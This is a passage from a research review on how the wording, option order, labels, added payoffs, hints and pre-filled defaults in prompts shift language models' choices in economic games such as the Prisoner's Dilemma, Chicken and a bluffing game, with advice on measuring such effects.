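Two copies that always pick the first option will match every time if they see the same list, but only half the time if each sees its own random order. If the researchers shuffled the lists separately for each player, a loss of 10.5 points is consistent with position alone deciding about a fifth of the games. This rough estimate ignores games in which only one copy relied on position. The unshuffled score therefore overstated how well the models could find a sensible meeting point in the story. Choosing by position would be harmless between two agents with identical prompts, but useless to an agent whose counterpart works from a different document.

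The names of the actions can matter as much as their order. Renaming Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square changed near-total cooperation into mixed play, and Herr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 chose the label U more often than V. Letters are safer than loaded words, but they aren't necessarily neutral, so a tester still has to swap them between actions.

### Payoffs written as numbers

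Most real prompts don't contain a payoff table. A typical story from Cobben and colleagues casts the model as a defense minister deciding whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. If both sides accept, they keep rough military parity. If the rival secretly goes ahead while the minister's country holds back, the rival dominates the region. The story's wording ranks the four outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but doesn't assign them points.

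The researchers then added the point values to the stories and measured how often two copies of a model reached a Nash equilibrium and how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Across the 14 models tested with and without the point values, adding them made equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken 7.7 percentage points more common and outcomes with the highest total payoff 10.6 percentage points less common.

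The effect varied greatly between models, so the average drop of ten points is a poor guide to how any one of them will respond. Welfare-maximizing choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and they rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Removing the story altogether had a larger effect. The models played the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91 percent of the time on average when given only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. They reached mutual cooperation in 47 percent of these games when given the stories without numbers.

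Chance probably doesn't explain the average shift. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of 278 stories, the overall share of welfare-maximizing choices typically varied by only 1.6 points. The stories may share a style, because GPT-5.1 both wrote and selected them. Two people sorted 30 of the stories by game without seeing the numbers and agreed on 26, so the wording seems to convey each game's structure.

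A harder objection is that the numbers add information. A minister who reads that an arms race means "constant risk of autonomous misfires" may care about the people those misfires would kill. A minister who sees a payoff of, say, −4 may assume that the figure already includes everything worth caring about. Removing the story also removes everyone except the two players, so it is fairly reasonable for a model to choose more selfishly, and the test doesn't meet the strict definition of a payoff-preserving rewording.

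It is hard to predict an agent's behavior from a laboratory game. A model may defect nearly every time when the game is presented as a bare payoff table, yet cooperate in half of the realistic cases. Cooperation in a story is no more reliable as a predictor, since the agent may stop cooperating when someone adds a spreadsheet of expected profits to its prompt.

The choice of model can matter much more than the numbers. In the story versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time, while pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2 percent of the time.

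### Hints about how to play

People often add advice to a prompt to get better play from a model. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini in Rock Paper Scissors. The best strategy in that game is to choose each move at random a third of the time, since an opponent can exploit any other pattern. Vidler and Walsh tested seven prompts, each in 100 games between two copies of the model, giving 200 choices per prompt.

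Across the prompts, the model chose Rock between 61 and 90 percent of the time. When told to choose one of the three moves, it chose Rock 75 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the wording to "Randomly choose", that rose to 90 percent, so an opponent who always played Paper would have won nine games in ten. When the prompt also said that randomizing was the optimal strategy, the model still chose Rock 87 percent of the time.

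The rise from 75 to 90 percent is about four times the standard error for samples of this size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bottom of the range is less certain, because the prompt that produced 61 percent Rock in 100 games produced 69 percent in 1,000 games. Some of the spread between prompts was therefore probably noise, and roughly 70 to 90 percent is a better guess for the range.

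The model chose Paper and Scissors less often when each was listed first. Paper's share fell from 25 to 13 percent, and Scissors' share fell from 14 to 7 percent. An order effect found in one game can therefore be reversed in another.

The hint had too strong an effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The basic prompt stated the payoffs: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 10 for the defector and 0 for the other. In one-shot games, both copies cooperated 93 percent of the time. When Vidler and Walsh added the hint, a sentence saying that the game's Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, mutual cooperation fell to 76 percent. With 100 games per prompt, that drop is too large to be due to chance.

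In a game of 100 rounds, both copies cooperated in every round with the basic prompt. With the extra sentence, they both defected in 99 rounds and never both cooperated. Each finished with about 100 points instead of 300.

That is a very large effect for one sentence, but the evidence is weaker than 100 rounds suggests. Each copy saw the full history, so the rounds weren't independent, and the point totals are consistent with only one 100-round game per prompt. In the one round without mutual defection, one copy cooperated and the other defected, as we would expect if a defection at the start had set off all the others. At least one copy defected in 24 percent of the one-shot games with the hint, so a second long game could well have opened with cooperation and gone differently.

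The sentence was also misleading in the longer game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium too if the players don't know when the game will end. A prompt writer who pastes in a textbook definition to make an agent smarter can easily make the same mistake, because the definition may describe a different game from the one the agent is playing.

Vidler and Walsh say they tried their prompts "opportunistically", a term they cite from the cooking chatbot study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. Their seven prompts are therefore not a fair sample of the ways to describe Rock Paper Scissors. The results prove that changes of wording can have a large effect on this model's choices, but we can't use them to estimate the typical effect.

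Telling a model what the other player will do can backfire in a different way. Cobben and colleagues tested versions of their stories in which the players exchanged messages or had a binding contract. In Chicken, the worst outcome for both players is that neither swerves. Six models reached this outcome in 6 percent of the original stories, 26 percent of those with messages, and 38 percent of those with a contract. Both copies of a model had been told that the other would swerve, so both went straight, which is the best reply to a player who swerves.

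These additions change the information in the game, so a change in play isn't a fault. Across all the games, they mostly helped. The most effective one, which described a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, raised welfare-maximizing choices by 31 points.

### A value already filled in

Agents often use forms and software that show a suggested number before they choose one. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how the sentence next to such a number affects seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

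In one game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The group does best if each takes about 11.5, the Nash equilibrium is about 18.4 each, and the resource collapses if the total goes above 92. In the other game, four players each contribute between 0 and 30 tokens. If the total reaches 60, they all get their contributions back plus a shared benefit; otherwise they lose what they gave.

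The prompt then showed a value already filled in, followed by one of four sentences. All four left the model free to choose another number. Instead of running each prompt many times, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They defined the pull of a filled-in value *d* as

pull = P(*d* | *d* filled in) − P(*d* | nothing filled in).

A pull of 0 means the suggestion did not change how likely the model was to choose that value, and a pull near 1 means the suggestion almost completely determined the choice. The averages were as follows.

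| Sentence after the filled-in value | Taking from the resource | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The value appears by default, and you should select whatever number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the value, and you should choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

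Inviting the model to select whatever it preferred had the weakest effect in both games. Individual models could respond very differently to different sentences. With 18 filled in, Llama 3.3 70B took exactly 18 tokens with a probability of 0.99 under the first sentence and 0.00 under the third. With 26 filled in, GPT-5.4 took 26 with a probability of 0.27 under the first sentence and 0.88 under the second, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. Nothing in the game makes 26 a good choice, and if all four players took it, the total would be 104 and the resource would collapse.

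The wording had little effect on other models. GPT-5.1 chose the suggested 26 with a probability above 0.9 however the sentence was worded, and Llama 3.3 70B almost never chose it. In the contribution game, the wording barely changed the choices of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. Llama was easy to steer toward 18 but not toward 26, which makes it hard to call a model suggestible or resistant to suggestion in general.

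The averages reported by Montero-Porras and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that wording matters more than the choice of model. In the resource game, the averages for the weakest and strongest sentences differed by 0.29, but the results under any one sentence had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across models and filled-in values. A safer conclusion is that neither the model nor the sentence alone predicts the result.

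The answer format also mattered. When the researchers allowed only 0, 15 or 30 tokens and changed nothing else in the instructions, the pull weakened in both games.

The experiment has two limits that matter for current agents. First, the researchers needed access to the models' answer probabilities, which excluded Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and they switched off reasoning in the GPT models. An agent that works through the payoffs before answering might be less influenced by the suggestion. Second, the models made only one choice each. In a comparable experiment with people, the effect of a default faded over repeated rounds once the default was gone.

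### Synonyms in a military crisis

The tests described so far don't cover the most ordinary kind of rewording, in which two people describe the same situation in slightly different sentences. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tried this with a fictional confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. The model had to recommend a course of action to the president in its own words. The researchers wrote two alternatives with the same meaning for each point in the briefing, then mixed the versions at random to make 20 prompts.

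The researchers set the temperature to zero and collected one answer per prompt. A program then scored how much the answers differed by comparing them word by word in context, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. On test sentences, swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign that two recommendations differed in substance.

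At a temperature of zero, the reworded briefings produced answers that differed more than they should for texts with the same meaning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they differed about as much as repeated answers to one unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-4's answers differed less. At a temperature of 1, the usual setting, repeated answers to the same prompt differed more than answers to the reworded briefings did at zero. Someone who uses these models at their usual settings would therefore see larger differences from chance than from a change of synonyms.

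Even the smaller effect may be partly due to chance. Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, which is why Shrivastava and colleagues left Claude out of this comparison. They didn't repeat identical prompts to the OpenAI models at that temperature, so they can't separate the remaining randomness from the effect of the wording.

The score also doesn't show the direction of a change. Two answers can differ because one proposes talks at the United Nations and the other a telephone hotline, or because one proposes talks and the other a blockade. The second difference would matter far more to a commander. The experiment is good evidence that the text of the advice isn't stable, but weak evidence that rewording a briefing makes a model more or less warlike.

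### How strong the evidence is, and whether newer models are steadier

| Change | Models | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about friends instead of business | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 | Cooperation up 44 points on average, or 31 after an assumed reduction | Good for these old models (Lorè and Heydari), but the exact rates come from charts and the story implies a goal |
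| Public goods game retold as a community project | Llama-3.3-70B, o1-mini | Llama's contributions 93.5% against 94.0%; o1-mini's free-riding down 24 points | Weak: one run of the retelling per model (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) |
| Order of two options | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B | 10 to 66 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning | Strong: balanced versions, 100 runs each (Herr and colleagues) |
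| Shuffled options in coordination stories | Models up to GPT-5.2 | Success down 10.5 points on average, 3 to 6 for the advanced models | Fairly strong: 180 stories (Cobben and colleagues) |
| Numbers added to a story | 14 models | Equilibrium play up 7.7 points, welfare-maximizing choices down 10.6 | Strong for the average, though the numbers add information (Cobben and colleagues) |
| "Randomly" added in Rock Paper Scissors | GPT-4o-mini | Rock up from 75% to 90% | Fairly strong for one model and one pair of prompts (Vidler and Walsh) |
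| Sentence naming the equilibrium | GPT-4o-mini | Mutual cooperation down from 93% to 76% in single games, and from 100% to 0% over 100 rounds | Fairly strong for single games, weak for the long game (Vidler and Walsh) |
| Sentence beside a filled-in value | Seven models, including GPT-5.4 | Average pull from 0.42 to 0.70 in one game and 0.15 to 0.43 in the other | Fairly strong for single choices without reasoning (Montero-Porras and colleagues) |
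| Synonyms in a crisis briefing | Four OpenAI models | About the same as a temperature of 0.2, less for GPT-4 | Weak: no control for leftover randomness (Shrivastava and colleagues) |

The effect sizes in the table aren't comparable, because each experiment used its own games and measure. The large effects of the friends story and option order also come from models that few people would now choose for an agent.

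Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of the options. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost much less than the average model when the options changed places. But progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-4o depended more on order than the older GPT-4-Turbo.

Other kinds of sensitivity haven't shrunk. Adding numbers to a story hardly affected GPT-4o but made the newer GPT-5 models considerably more selfish. The moral wording that Ye and colleagues tested in October 2026 shifted GPT-5.2's choices by 19 points, and one nearly meaningless change to a sentence shifted GPT-5.4's by 61. A newer model may be better at ignoring plainly irrelevant details, such as an option's position in a list, but still respond strongly to wording that could carry meaning. Replacing the model behind an agent is therefore likely to change the effects of the old prompt, but not necessarily to make them smaller.

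## Why wording alters the choice

Counting a model's answers under two wordings can show that the wording mattered, but not why. People who write prompts need to know why, because different causes need different fixes. The model may recognize a famous game and repeat the usual answer to it. A word like "exploit" may lead the model to apply the social norms that people attach to that word. The prompt may leave out a detail, such as whether the players will meet again, and the model may infer it from the wording and so play a slightly different game. Or the prompt may give the model a character, and the model may choose as that character would. All four explanations can be true at once, even for one model and one prompt, but they make different predictions.

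### Recalling the answer to a famous game

Textbooks discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma at length, so the training data of language models includes the standard advice about it. If a model relies on that advice, disguising the game should change its choices even when the payoffs stay the same, while changing the payoffs should have little effect as long as the game is still recognizable.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports a test that removes the clues step by step. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds, giving only their actions, without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which one of the copies cooperated.

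| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and states its equilibrium | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names the game only | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral task without the name | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, every payoff doubled plus one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Llama-3-8B looks like a case of recall. It nearly always defected when the prompt named the game, but cooperated in about half of the rounds without the name. (The 51 percent is very rough, because the researchers made only three to five runs per prompt and the results varied widely.)

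The three larger models cooperated with or without the name, so the name can't be the reason. They stopped only when the words Cooperate and Defect disappeared. That suggests they were responding to the words' moral tone, but the words are also the textbook labels and so a strong clue to the game. Labels such as "share" and "keep" would help separate the two explanations because they have a moral tone but aren't standard.

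Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the opposite test, keeping a familiar game but changing its payoffs. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refused the offered share of 100 points got 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants the most points should refuse any offer below 40.

Only one of 12 small open models did this consistently, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. In the ordinary game, people tend to switch from refusing to accepting near that level, so this looks like recall. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40, which looks more like a failure to take in the rules. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognized each game, and their answers didn't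 predict how they played.

Presenting a game as a story hides it more thoroughly than leaving out its name. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). Some prompts described the game openly, while others used a story with the same structure, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and avoided game theory terms. A program then played the strategies against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds.

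The strategies that began as stories were less extreme. When Claude's aggressive strategies met its cooperative ones, each side earned about 1.4 points a round under the open prompt and between 2.0 and 2.3 under the stories. Pairs of cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points under the open prompt and 2.64 under the stories, where 3 means full cooperation. The models still wrote strategies in the style of game theory, and Willis and colleagues concluded that the models had recognized the game's structure. But the disguise was partial, because the prompt revealed the real game before asking for the final strategy.

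*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses the game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess when the range is 0–100. The researchers disguised the game by moving the range to 100–200. Claude 3.5 Haiku handled the change better than the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which more often gave numbers outside the range and whose guesses changed more. The researchers suspect that the larger model had learned the familiar version too well.

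The invalid answers are hard to justify, but the changed guesses may reflect good reasoning. In the ordinary game, a player who expects an average of 50 aims for 33. In the shifted game, a player who expects an average of 150 aims for 100, which is the lowest number allowed. A model that thinks one step ahead should therefore guess differently in the two versions, even after we subtract the extra 100 from its guess in the shifted game.

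Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, report a much larger failure. A small Qwen model that did well on named games came close to an equilibrium in only 34 percent of random two-by-two payoff tables, even counting the best of four attempts. Always picking the action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72 percent of them. The missing names may not be the only cause, since some of the random games require a precise mix of actions, while most textbook examples have a simpler answer.

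Stronger models seem to depend less on recognizing the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the most advanced models played disguised tic-tac-toe about as well as the ordinary version. Under one disguise, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named the game in their reasoning less often than several smaller models, yet played at least as well. These results may tell us little about cooperation, because a player can work out the best move in tic-tac-toe and the game carries no moral lesson.

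A model can also recognize a game and still play it badly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a round against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. Words such as "strategy" and "some players" kept appearing in readouts of the model's internal state, so it had apparently recognized an economic game. Its reasoning raised the possibility early on that the opponent was copying it, but then turned to punishment and exploitation, and the model defected.

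### Words that carry norms

People respond to labels too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". In the first round, roughly one-third of the students cooperated under the Wall Street name and roughly two-thirds under the Community name. Players with a reputation for cooperating were no more likely to cooperate than the rest. The people who predicted the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

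The human evidence suggests that the name given to the dilemma mainly changes what people expect of each other. According to *Investigating Dishonesty*, the name's effect disappears when the players move one after the other. The second player then already knows what the first has done, so the name adds no information about that choice. If the name worked by making cooperation seem more proper, it should still affect what the second player does.

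Dictator games, in which one person divides money and the other has no say, give mixed results: one study found no effect of framing, while another, which used the language of taxes, found one. But expectations can't easily explain the costlier punishment under moral labels in the experiment by Mieth and colleagues, because participants already knew their partner's move when they chose whether to punish.

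The three larger models, which otherwise cooperated almost every time, did so in only 0 to 39 percent of rounds in six randomly generated dilemmas with the neutral labels Circle and Square. This is the best evidence that norms influence models' choices. Cobben and colleagues similarly found 91 percent mutual defection when prompts gave only the payoffs.

Willis and colleagues also came across the effect of a norm by accident. In one of their stories, academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when the team moved a similar situation to commercial engineering.

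*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* examines how Llama-3-8B processes the wording of a prompt. The researchers converted each layer's state into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Under all four prompts with the words Cooperate and Defect, the probability of cooperating rose to between 93 and 95 percent near the end of the network, then fell below 40 percent in the last layer. With Circle and Square, this rise didn't happen. The words therefore affect the model's internal processing even though it usually ends up defecting.

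The paper also claims that the size of the last layer's correction tracks how much different models cooperate when they reason before answering, but its own figures contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading of the three models examined, at 82 percent, but defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

That switch from always cooperating to almost always defecting suggests that the word influences the model through a quick association that a few sentences of reasoning can override. But the prompt in that test also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so the model may have followed that hint.

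### Gaps that the wording fills

Most prompts leave out something that affects the best choice. A prompt with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, may not say whether the players will meet again. Against a player who answers the first defection by defecting for good, cooperation pays if the chance *p* of another round satisfies

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the prompt calls the other player "a stranger at a market", the model might assume a 20 percent chance of another round each time. Cooperating throughout would then earn 3.75 points on average, and defecting would earn 5.25. If the prompt instead says "your regular supplier", the model might assume an 80 percent chance. Cooperating would then earn 15 points and defecting 9, so the better choice changes even though the payoff table stays the same.

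The effect of a phrase also depends on the payoffs. In the games that Vidler and Walsh used, defecting alone paid 10 points instead of 5, which raises the threshold to 7/9, or about 0.78. A phrase that suggests a 60 percent chance of another round would justify cooperation if defecting alone paid 5 points but not if it paid 10.

If this explanation is right, wording should stop mattering once the prompt states the missing facts. GPT-4's cooperation between friends fits, because the model justified it by mentioning a long-term relationship that wasn't in the prompt. (Such justifications may be rationalizations, though pricing experiments provide evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its choices.) *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models in repeated-dilemma tournaments reasoned about how long the game would last and what their opponents were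 doing.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Ye and colleagues' two prompts both stated the number of rounds, the payoffs and the goal, yet GPT-5.2 still responded to the "exploit" wording. The main fact still missing was what sort of player the opponent was, so for the explanation to hold, that gap would have to account for the whole difference.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond when the prompt does state the relationship between the players. They had five small open models choose between actions named Blue and Yellow, and told them either that they would face the same player throughout or that the opponent would keep changing. In a comparable experiment, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. Qwen cooperated in every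 round of both versions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation rate was only slightly lower than with a fixed partner (88 percent, down from 93), and Phi's was higher (50 percent, up from 28).

A model that ignores an explicit statement about its partner is unlikely to draw subtle conclusions from a hint. But each result seems to rest on a single game of 100 rounds. The changing opponents also had no memory, so the two versions differed in more than one way. The finding may not apply to larger models.

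### Acting in character

Instructions often describe the person an agent acts for. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, and if the role account is right, such a description leads it to produce what that kind of person would say and do. The effect should show up throughout a conversation, including in details unrelated to norms or to predicting the other side.

In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer agent talked to a seller agent about wireless headphones for up to four turns. Some buyers received a description of a shopper, from a graduate student on a very tight budget to a serious audiophile, but no dollar amount. The researchers assigned each description a target value between $50 and $500. Other buyers received one of these amounts as a budget, with strict instructions to keep it secret. A third agent read the conversation and estimated the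 most the buyer would pay. The table shows how much the estimate rose for each extra dollar of the target value or budget.

| Version | Rise in the estimate per dollar |
|---|---|
| Description of the shopper | $1.00 |
| Description without any financial vocabulary | $0.85 |
| First version, with clues to the shopper's identity deleted from the conversation | $0.93 |
| Secret dollar budget | $0.21 |

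The buyers' descriptions revealed far more than their secret budgets did. The buyer playing the student worried about whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the one playing the audiophile asked about technical details and didn't object to high prices. Rewriting the surrounding instructions barely mattered; the rise was $0.99 under one wording and $1.00 under the other. Changing the description could matter a lot, as three characters whom the researchers all meant to be worth $300 produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

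Alavi and Nozari conclude that the information comes from how the agent shops, not from who it says it is. The third version doesn't quite prove that, because the researchers deleted the identity clues only after the conversation. The seller had already heard them and could have suggested cheaper headphones to the student, and the third agent could still read the seller's suggestions and prices. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every part, and it may be unusually good at reading its own hints.

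The descriptions also changed the buyer's payoffs, because a tight budget changes what a purchase is worth. The experiment is good evidence that an agent adopts a whole style of shopping from a few sentences, but it doesn't measure how much a character changes behaviour when the buyer's interests stay the same.

A model may lean toward cooperation or aggression even when its prompt assigns it no attitude. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99 percent of rounds, almost the same as the cooperative ones (100 percent) and far more than the aggressive ones (30 percent).

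### Changes that carry no meaning

None of these explanations accounts for a model that changes its choice because two options swapped places. In Bin Tareaf's tests, swapping the order of the actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. In a game where agents try to settle on a shared name, Phi-3 agents succeeded in 90 percent of runs when their persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was a table.

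Changes in form alone had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content had a significant effect in 56 of 111. The content changes included some that aren't rewordings, such as a lower temperature or a larger group, so the second figure overstates how often rewording that changes the meaning matters.

### Whose fault it is, and what to do about it

| Cause | Is the change in behaviour a fault? | Remedy |
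|---|---|---|
| Recalling a famous game | Yes, if the standard answer doesn't suit the actual payoffs | Leave out the game's name, ask the model to compare the payoffs, and check whether it responds when they change |
| Norms attached to a word | Only if the principal didn't intend the norm | Use neutral names for the actions and state any moral limits separately |
| A gap in the prompt | Usually not, since the prompt was incomplete | State how many rounds there are, who the other player is and whose results count |
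| A role | Not if the principal chose the role | Write the role deliberately and leave out personal details the task doesn't need |
| Order or layout | Yes | Vary the order and layout in tests, or use a steadier model |

The remedies can interfere with one another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may stop a model from repeating a stock answer, but it cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points in Bin Tareaf's repeated dilemma. A principal who preferred the earlier level of cooperation would have to ask for it explicitly.

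Roles are the hardest to correct, because the details that make an agent useful can also reveal private information about its principal. Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction in the prompt can prevent this. They may be right, but they gave the secrecy instruction only to buyers with a dollar budget. They didn't test a buyer that was given a description and told not to reveal its price sensitivity while shopping.

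Earlier experiments don't show what caused many of the effects they found. GPT-5.2 may have cooperated more under the "exploit" wording because the word implies that the action is wrong, because "the other person" sounds like someone who will cooperate in return, or because the prompt suggests a fair-minded character. A one-shot version with the same explicit goal would rule out the second possibility. If the effect remained, it would still be hard to separate the influence of the moral judgment from that of the suggested character.

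Until researchers settle why this happens, the best first step for a prompt writer is to add the missing facts, because the agent needs them whatever caused the shift. If the wording then stops affecting the choice, the missing facts were probably the cause. If it doesn't, the writer can try neutral labels next.

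## Measuring the effect of wording without being misled

To test whether adding the missing facts to a prompt, or replacing a loaded word with a neutral one, makes a difference, a researcher can run both prompts and count the model's choices. A small mistake in the counting can reverse the result. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier finding that rewording a game stopped two models from bluffing. After the rewording, one model had bluffed as often as before and the other about eight times as often.

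### A bluffing game and a result that reversed

In each of ten rounds, two players each receive a private number from 1 to 6. Each player then claims a number equal to or higher than the real one and sets a threshold. A player challenges if the opponent's claim reaches that threshold. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

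In one equilibrium, a player whose private number is 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. One in three claims of 6 is then a bluff, so a challenge earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points on average, and the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often. Players with a 3 or lower bluff two-thirds of the time. The bluff rates below also count only players with these low numbers, because there is little reason to bluff with a high one.

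Pechon-Elkins and Chun had copies of each model play each other under three prompts, with ten games per prompt. The original prompt presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, the formal version described it in academic language, and the minimal version gave little more than the payoffs.

| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first report | – | 0% | 0% |
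| GPT-4o-mini, corrected | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, first report | – | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, corrected | 59% | 59% | 58% |

The four zeros came from a missing field in the log. The program that calculated bluff rates read the moves from a record of earlier rounds, but runs with the two reworded prompts didn't save that record. The program found no moves and reported a rate of zero instead of missing data. The models had played normally, and the correct rates were still in the raw results.

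### Choosing the rewordings

The corrected result shows that GPT-4o-mini responded to some difference between the prompts, but it doesn't show which one. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", with a worked example. The other two updated the range of legal claims each round, such as 2 to 6 for a player with a 2, which may have drawn attention to the room for bluffing. The original always gave the range as 1 to 6 and stated the lower limit in a sentence. Separating these possible causes would take at least four prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the word and its example and updating or not updating the range.

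Each rewording must also keep the payoffs the same, and the writer has to check this in the program as well as in the text. For the bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first version described payoffs that their program had never used. In another of their games, both players got a message saying they would earn a point, but only one of them received the point. The safest check is to run every combination of moves through the scoring program and compare the results with the payoffs stated in each prompt.

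A person needs to check automatic paraphrases. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases of test instructions, and a manual check rejected 10 percent in one set of tasks and 16 percent in another. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) withdrew an earlier test of models that grade text, partly because one of its prompts had swapped the meaning of the answers. A program now checks that both prompts in a pair ask for the same set of answers with the same meaning, but it can't check whether two differently worded questions ask for the same judgement.

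*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) points out that there is no well-defined population of prompts to sample from, so no set of rewordings is a random sample. An average over twelve prompts describes only those twelve, so a report should also give the result for each one.

### Testing whether the model understood the rules

A model may choose differently under a new wording because it understood one version of the rules better. The most direct test of understanding is to ask the model questions with known answers, such as how many points it gets if it claims 5 and the opponent catches the bluff. These questions belong in a separate conversation, since answering them before the game would change the prompt under test.

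Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, show that the way researchers obtain an answer can greatly change how a model appears to cooperate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 121 two-player games with different payoffs and tried four methods. When the model had to reply with only the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. When it could write a long answer, from which a second model extracted the choice, it cooperated more in games where cooperating was to its advantage. A prompt that led it through the reasoning made this pattern clearer. In the fourth method, the second model also screened the answers for faulty logic, and Llama's choices closely resembled those of people who had played the same games (a correlation of 0.89).

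A researcher could report that this model plays at random or that it plays like a person, depending on the method. The longer methods change the prompt as well as the scoring, so the clearer pattern they produce isn't just the same behaviour measured with less noise.

Screening answers can also make wording seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a model cooperates in 50 of 100 runs under each of two prompts. The screen rejects no answers under the first prompt, but under the second it rejects 30 defecting answers because their reasoning is muddled. The model then cooperates in 50 of the remaining 70 runs, or 71 percent, so the second prompt seems to raise cooperation by 21 percentage points. Anyone who screens answers should therefore report how many they rejected under each prompt and also compare the prompts using all the answers.

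### Fixing the opponent and the random draws

Claude Haiku bluffed 59 percent of the time against itself under the original prompt, but 73 percent of the time in the main experiment, where it mostly played other models. In a second batch of games against itself, it bluffed 55 percent of the time, so the opponent probably affects how often it bluffs.

When a model plays against itself, changing the prompt for both players also changes the opponent's behavior. GPT-4o-mini may have bluffed more partly because its opponent, which had the same new prompt, set different thresholds. To measure the effect on one player, the tester should give the new prompt only to that player. The simplest opponents are short programs, such as one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the other player's last move. If the opponent is a model, its version and prompt should stay the same.

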